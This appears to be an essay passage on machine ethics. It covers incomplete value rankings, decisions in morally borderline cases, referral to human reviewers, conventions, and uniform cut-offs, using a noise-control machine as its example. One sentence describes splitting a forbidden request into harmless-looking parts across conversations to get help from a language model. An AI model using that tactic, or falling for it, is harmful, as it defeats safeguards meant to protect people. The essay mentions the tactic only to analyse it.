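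Chawla and colleagues suggest that models contain several sets of preferences, as a parliament contains several parties. But in their own results, it also took almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have one correct order. Inconsistent choices can therefore come from patchy knowledge, so they do not show that the options lack a ranking or that a model has several sets of values. The models also had no way to answer that two people were equal or unranked.

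*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can recognise that a comparison is open. The models had to work out what followed from information about someone's preferences. Given complete rankings, they almost always committed to an answer, sometimes when the rankings did not determine one. Given partial rankings, which leave some pairs unranked, they sometimes called a settled comparison undetermined. These are logic problems about stated preferences, so a model that solved them all might still misjudge which moral comparisons are open.

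### Objectives that leave some pairs unranked

An engineer might avoid combining several objectives into a single number. The usual method, Pareto optimisation, discards any option that another matches on every objective and beats on at least one. The remaining options may still be easy to rank. Wang gives the example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each is better on at least one objective, so the method keeps both. It also doesn't distinguish options that are equally good overall from options that cannot be ranked.

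Asking the public to set the weights does not remove the problem either. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe a system that must decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. If the system gives three points to censoring the picture and four to leaving it up, someone has already weighed the child's dignity against the historical record. They argue that a method for merging people's preferences only moves this decision to a place where it may be harder to see.

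*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) concludes that high-stakes systems should not rank everything. Eckersley starts from population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking can satisfy certain attractive conditions together. One of his theorems works as follows. The numbers are invented, and a welfare level from 1 to 3 means a life barely worth living.

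| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A million people at 100 |
| 2 | The same million at 101, and a vast number of others at 1 |
| 3 | As many people as in world 2, all at 2 |
| 4 | The same number again, all at 3 |

World 2 is at least as good as world 1, because the original people are better off and the added lives are worth living. World 3 is at least as good as world 2, because it is perfectly equal and, if enough people were added, the gain to them outweighs the loss to the million. World 4 is better than world 3, because everyone is better off. So world 4 is better than world 1. Yet many people find it obvious that a world of very happy people is at least as good as a world of any size where lives are barely worth living. These four judgements form a cycle, so no set of scores can satisfy them all.

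Some philosophers give up one of the judgements and accept that the vast world is better. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about which judgement to drop. Learning the objective from human feedback does not help if the result is still a complete ranking. He proposes two alternatives.

The first is a partial ranking, in which the machine may find one option better, find the two equal, or leave the comparison open. At least two of the four comparisons must then stay open. If only the comparison between worlds 1 and 4 were open, the other three would settle it by implying that world 4 was better.

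The second alternative is to assign a probability to each complete ranking. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one of the four judgements, so the judgements' probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement must have a 25% or greater chance of being wrong. For a circle of n judgements, that minimum is 1/n. This approach suits someone who thinks there is a correct ranking that nobody knows. A partial ranking suits that person too, as well as someone who thinks there is no correct ranking.

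The theorems are sound, but they concern choices about who will exist, and a program that handles noise complaints makes few such choices. Eckersley expects similar results for goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but for most of these he offers only a conjecture. For the noise-complaint program, the small-improvement argument is a more direct reason to leave some pairs of options unranked, since it requires only two different goods and a small improvement to one of them.

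The main objection, which Eckersley calls the largest difficulty, is that a machine with a partial ranking still has to act. If it does nothing because it cannot rank worlds 1 and 2, it has in effect chosen whichever world already exists. A critic can say that leaving the comparison open only postpones the choice a complete ranking would have made. But a machine that records the comparison as open can at least tell its users that its values did not settle the choice, which a machine that gives each world a single score cannot do.

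## What should a machine do in a borderline case?

A machine that leaves a moral question open still has to act. Suppose a block of flats lets a machine control the speakers in its party room, and a party is still loud at midnight. If the machine does nothing, or waits for advice, the neighbours stay awake, just as they would if it had decided in the host's favour.

Refusing to act can also be borderline wrong. Dougherty describes a physician whose patient has strong reasons for an abortion, at a stage when the foetus is a borderline case of a moral person. The physician has no conscientious objection, and neither the law nor her profession sets a precise age. If the foetus were clearly not a person, she would have to perform the abortion. Since it is a borderline case, it is unclear whether performing the abortion is wrong, and also unclear whether refusing is.

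### Treating vagueness as uncertainty

The simplest policy is to handle a borderline case as if it had a hidden answer. The machine gives each possible verdict a probability and picks the action with the highest expected value. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, tests this idea on a man called Alpha, who cares only about himself. Alpha is about to enter a cabinet that will change him so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, will still be Alpha. A broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha pays a small sum now. Otherwise Alpha can spend the money on a few last nights of partying. Williams gives the outcomes these values:

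| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha invests | 100 | −100 |
| Alpha keeps the money | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and keeping the money would have an expected value of −40, so he should invest. In the vague version, he may know exactly what will happen to every particle in his body, yet it is still vague whether he survives. No chance event gives him a 50% probability of surviving, and Williams sees no obvious way to combine the two columns.

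A designer could set the weights by the share of precisifications that support each verdict. But higher-order vagueness makes it unclear which precisifications to count, so the weights would be partly invented. Sometimes this does little harm. For example, if Alpha gains 90 from investing if he is Omega and loses 10 if he is not, investing is the better bet whenever the probability that he is Omega is above 10%. But when the stakes on the two sides are nearly equal, the choice depends on the invented weights.

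The policy is most natural on the epistemic account, where there is a fact to be uncertain about. Williams points out in *Indeterminate Oughts* that even then the designer has to decide what kind of uncertainty it is. His example is a voter who remembers exactly what he said to a candidate at a party, but who was so drunk and spoke so ambiguously that his words are a borderline case of a promise.

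Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if it has a certain feature and 0 if it does not, and it is a borderline case of having the feature. If uncertainty about whether it has the feature is uncertainty about the facts, with even odds, the outcome is worth 0.5, so an alternative worth 0.8 is better. If it is uncertainty about moral principles, Williams thinks it should be left out of the calculation. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and the agent cannot tell whether it is better than the alternative. Williams leans towards treating the uncertainty as factual but knows of no compelling argument for doing so.

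Dougherty offers some indirect support for treating borderline cases like cases of ordinary uncertainty. A driver who feels a bump and wonders whether he has hit a neighbour's pet feels something between guilt and no guilt. Dougherty tentatively suggests that similar ambivalence is appropriate for someone whose party is a borderline case of wrongdoing. If the same feelings suit both cases, perhaps the same way of choosing suits them too. However, the host has no unknown fact to check, unlike the driver, who can stop the car and look.

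### Clearly permissible or not clearly wrong

A cautious designer might tell the machine to do only what is clearly permissible. This works well if a harmless option with few drawbacks is always available, but it rules out everything the physician could do. Williams argues that a rule for making decisions has to be one people can follow, and no one can follow "do neither" when the only choices are to perform the abortion or refuse.

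Caution also favours one side, because a machine that allows nothing doubtful treats every borderline party as wrong in practice. If parties are clearly permissible only until 11 pm, it will turn off the music at 11, and the host will lose an hour that was not clearly impermissible.

The opposite policy is to allow anything that is not clearly wrong. It always leaves the physician an option, and Williams defends a version of it. If the physician performs the abortion, anyone who blames her for it has to claim that it was wrong, and so has to take a side on the unsettled question.

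But this policy allows too much. Williams imagines someone who has promised to bring something blue to a bowerbird, a bird that loves blue objects, and who has a blue plastic spoon and a greenish-blue plastic fork. The policy permits bringing the fork because that would not clearly break the promise, but the person should obviously bring the spoon.

Someone who believes in degrees of truth can tell him to choose whichever option is permissible to the highest degree. Williams's own answer does not use degrees. A person who brings the fork has not clearly done wrong, but he has settled an open question arbitrarily and could just as easily have settled it the other way. Williams compares this to an unreliable coffee machine that sometimes makes great coffee. A good agent avoids relying on such a process when a clearly permissible option is available.

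That is right about the spoon, which has no extra drawbacks. It is less convincing about the party, where the clearly permissible option is to stop the music at eleven. A machine that always prefers the clear option, whatever the drawbacks, will be as restrictive as the cautious one.

### Making up one's mind

When every option is borderline, the machine can choose one precisification and keep to it. Williams calls the human version of this making up one's mind. Unlike a choice between two equally good cakes, the decision also applies to later cases. If the voter decides that what he said to Mary was not a promise, he resolves to treat similar drunken remarks the same way. A machine that turned off the music at midnight this week would do so again next week, which makes it as predictable as a written rule.

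The first choice has no justification. Williams accepts that it could easily have gone the other way, and thinks people are right to feel uneasy about this when the stakes are high. Dougherty explains why arbitrary choices seem worse in ethics than elsewhere. We normally show respect for the people we affect by giving them reasons, and here we can justify the procedure but not the result.

He also notices that people would rather toss a coin than let someone choose arbitrarily, though both are arbitrary. He explains that everyone can see the coin is unbiased, while even the person choosing may doubt her own motives. A language model's supposedly arbitrary verdict may likewise reflect a bias from its training that nobody has noticed, but anyone can check a public draw.

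In his earlier paper, Williams considers a rule called Randomize. If 60% of the precisifications favour turning off the music, the machine turns it off with 60% probability. If the machine randomized afresh for every party, it could treat identical hosts differently on the same night. Williams avoids this by holding that each choice constrains later ones. Two machines might draw the line in different places at first, but each would apply its own line consistently afterwards.

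### When to ask a person

Many designers would rather refer a doubtful case to a human. Suppose that a wrong decision counts as a loss of 10 and a referral as a loss of 2, and that the machine's score is the probability that the noise is wrong. At a score of 0.3, leaving the music on has an expected loss of 3 and turning it off has an expected loss of 7, so the machine should refer the case. At 0.1, leaving the music on has an expected loss of only 1, so the machine should do that. In general, it should refer whenever the chance of error in its best verdict exceeds 0.2, that is, whenever the score is between 0.2 and 0.8.

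This replaces one sharp line at 0.5 with two, at 0.2 and 0.8. At a score of 0.19 the machine decides alone, and at 0.21 it wakes the caretaker. Crossing either line brings a visit from the caretaker rather than immediately ending the party. The lines also depend on the costs. If wrongly leaving the music on costs 40, and wrongly turning it off still costs 10, the machine should refer cases between 0.05 and 0.8.

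The calculation so far assumes that the human is always right. If she errs in 10% of cases, the expected loss from a referral is 2 + 1 = 3, and the range for referral shrinks to scores between 0.3 and 0.7. If she errs in 30%, the expected loss is 5, and referring a case is never worthwhile, because the machine's own verdict has an expected loss of at most 5, at a score of 0.5.

A rule that refers cases to a caretaker based only on the machine's score will send her many in which her judgement is no better than the machine's. A score of 0.5 may mean that the machine lacks a fact, such as whether the neighbours are at home, and a caretaker who can knock on doors will then do much better. But the score may also be 0.5 because the party itself is borderline. If there is a hidden line, the caretaker cannot see it either, and she will be right only about half the time. Referral then has an expected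 loss of 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 5 if the machine decides. If there is no hidden line, there is no error for her to avoid.

A person can still help in other ways. The neighbours can give up their right to complain, which the caretaker cannot do for them. If the nurse next door is the only person affected and says she doesn't mind the music until one, her consent makes the party permissible. So asking her may be better than asking an expert on noise.

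In a footnote to *Vague Value*, Dougherty imagines being told to "bring the red object" when there are two objects, both borderline red. This may be frustrating, but it poses no deep puzzle, because the command was simply a bad one, like driving directions with too little detail. A machine given such a command should ask the speaker, who can clarify what they want. Asking works less well for a moral question, because the speaker cannot make an act right by saying that it is. Dougherty argues that someone who learns that it is unsettled whether aborting a nineteen-week foetus is "permissible" still has to decide what to do.

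A human reviewer can explain the decision, hear an appeal and take responsibility. These are good reasons to refer a borderline case even when the reviewer is no better than the machine at finding the answer, but doing these things takes time. If a platform handles a million messages a day and refers 3% of them, it needs 60 reviewers who each read 500 a day, with about a minute per message. Hurried reviewers make more mistakes and have little time to hear appeals.

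### Do models hold back in the right cases?

A referral policy also requires the machine to recognise which cases to refer. Recent evidence on this is mixed and mostly indirect. Russo and colleagues recorded firm verdicts from models on dilemmas that divide people, but those verdicts do not show whether the models recognised the disagreement. The models in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* sometimes mistook open questions for settled ones and vice versa, but only in logic problems.

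A designer might have the model judge a case several times and refer it if the answers differ. The refund experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that this check can miss close calls. The model gave the same answer to one of them in all six attempts, and that answer reversed when the researchers changed the decisions recorded on past cases, so the check would not have flagged the case either time.

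The share of cases a model refers is little evidence of whether it can recognize borderline ones. Suppose that 20 out of 100 parties are borderline. A model that refers 30 at random will refer about 6 borderline cases and 24 clear ones. Another model might refer all 20 borderline cases and 10 clear cases close to them. Both refer 30% of cases, but only the second can tell borderline cases from clear ones. To test for this ability, researchers could vary the hour and check whether referrals cluster around midnight. They would also have to vary the missing facts separately, since those are what a human can most easily supply.

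### Letting a convention decide

Residents can settle the case of the midnight party by voting, but Dougherty argues that they can also settle it without a vote. Suppose Jones arbitrarily ends her party at midnight. Smith follows her example the next week, and Bloggs the week after. Eventually every party on the street ends by midnight.

Whether this changes what is permissible depends on how the neighbours take it. If they only tolerate each party grudgingly, a midnight party is as borderline as before. If they all come to accept midnight as the usual finishing time on their street, and everyone knows this, they have in effect withdrawn their complaints about noise before midnight and accepted a duty to stop then. The habit has the same moral effect as an explicit agreement because the neighbours have consented in both cases.

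The need for consent limits what conventions can do. If an oppressed group has learned to defer to a privileged one, its acceptance does not release the privileged group from its obligations. Nor can a majority give up a minority's complaints, unless the minority accepts that the majority should decide such matters. Silence can count as assent only if people could have objected without much trouble. A company therefore cannot claim that its users have accepted where it draws the line merely because few of them complain, especially if the complaint form is hard to find.

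Abortion is another case where convention has limits. A community cannot simply agree to make ending the life of a borderline person clearly permissible, because the doubt about the act does not come from claims that its other members could withdraw. They can agree not to punish women or physicians, legally or socially, but the act remains borderline wrong. They can also bind themselves to a stricter rule, but that would take away a freedom that matters greatly to many women.

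A machine has a good justification for following local custom about noise if the custom is fair and people accept it. The same justification does not apply to every moral question that a community is used to answering in one way.

### Turning the music down

So far the machine has mostly had to choose between leaving the music on and turning it off. It could also turn it down. Suppose the three responses have these values on two precisifications of "wrong" (the numbers are invented):

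| Response | If the noise is wrong | If it is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the music on | 0 | 10 |
| Turn it down | 7 | 7 |
| Turn it off | 10 | 0 |

With equal weights, turning the music down has an expected value of 7, compared with 5 for either extreme. But Williams's earlier paper also considers a rule called Caprice, which permits an action only if it is best on at least one precisification. Turning it down is best on neither, so Caprice forbids it. Williams describes his approach as opposed to compromise.

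This seems like the wrong result for the party. If quieter music is clearly permissible at midnight, the machine has found an acceptable option, and it doesn't matter that another option would be better on every precisification. The rule is more plausible for someone like Alpha, who wants the best outcome for himself.

A graded response also avoids a sudden change. The machine could lower the maximum volume a little every minute from 11 pm to 1 am, so that a small difference in time makes only a small difference in volume. Residents could still argue about when the volume should start to fall and how fast, but a host would not lose her whole party by running a minute over.

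Compromise fails when the middle option serves nobody. If the quieter music is too soft to dance to but still loud enough to wake the nurse, its value might be 3 on both precisifications, and either extreme would be better. Some choices have no middle option. The physician must either perform the abortion or not, and a platform must either delete a message or keep it, though it can limit how far the message spreads or add a warning.

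The penalty can vary too. Dougherty thinks neighbours may reasonably feel something between resentment and acceptance towards the host of a borderline party. A fine would treat her as a clear wrongdoer, but the machine can turn off the music without recording an offence.

### One more minute

A host who knows that the machine judges each request separately can ask for one more minute, then another. In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar problem, the puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agonising). Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next.

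At every step, the money seems worth more than an increase in pain he cannot notice. If he always accepts, he ends up in agony with $10 million, and would gladly return the money to go back to 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences form a circle, so he cannot work out where to stop by judging one step at a time.

A critic can reply that some of the steps must make him worse off, even if he can't feel it, because a thousand harmless steps could not add up to agony. This may be true, but he still wouldn't know which steps to refuse. Quinn advises him to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though the next step will still look attractive when he gets there.

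The party works the same way. A host who starts asking at 10 pm needs 300 one-minute extensions to reach 3 am, and refusing any one of them seems petty. The machine should compare each request with the whole evening as well as the previous minute. If it sets a midnight limit beforehand, the host can still say at midnight that one more minute will hardly hurt. That will be just as true at 12.01, so a machine that accepts this reason once has no ground for rejecting it the next time. It can still make an exception for a different kind of reason, such as guests waiting for a delayed taxi.

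Keeping to a plan requires a record of the earlier steps. Someone who wants forbidden help from a language model can split the request into twenty harmless-looking parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. A model that receives only one part cannot judge the whole request. A developer can let the model remember earlier conversations, but then it also keeps more information about users who meant no harm.

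### The same line for millions of people

A machine that always applies the same line also differs from a human judge in scale, because it can decide cases that would otherwise be spread among many judges with different lines. If those judges' cut-offs were spread evenly between 11.30 pm and 12.30 am, about 60% of them would condemn a party that ends at 12.06 am, and 40% would accept it. If a million such parties came before these judges, about 400,000 hosts would win, whereas a single machine with its line at midnight would rule against all million.

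The machine is fairer in one respect, because no host loses merely by getting a strict judge. If the line is badly placed, one correction also fixes every later case. But until then, the same people lose every time. The line might also burden one group more than another, such as people who work late shifts and meet their friends afterwards, and they would have no chance of getting a lenient judge.

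Uniformity matters more when people depend on getting a second chance. Suppose a job applicant is a borderline case of "trustworthy", and each of ten employers independently has a 50% chance of accepting her. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use the same system, and it has a 50% chance of placing her on the wrong side of its line, that chance rises to 50%. She may then be unable to find work, even though each employer is as likely to accept her as before.

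Variation among human judges also leaves evidence that a case is close. When judges split 60 to 40, the records show the disagreement. A single machine leaves a million identical verdicts, which look like agreement. A later system trained on those verdicts will learn the midnight line as though the parties on either side of it had been clear cases.

How much variation to keep therefore depends on what people lose by it. On a single street, a shared cutoff for noise is worth having, and the residents can choose it themselves. A company that sells the same machine to thousands of streets can let each street set its own hour instead of imposing midnight on all of them. In hiring, each employer could apply the same cutoff to all its applicants, while different employers use different defensible cutoffs, so that someone who narrowly fails at one firm still has a chance at the next.
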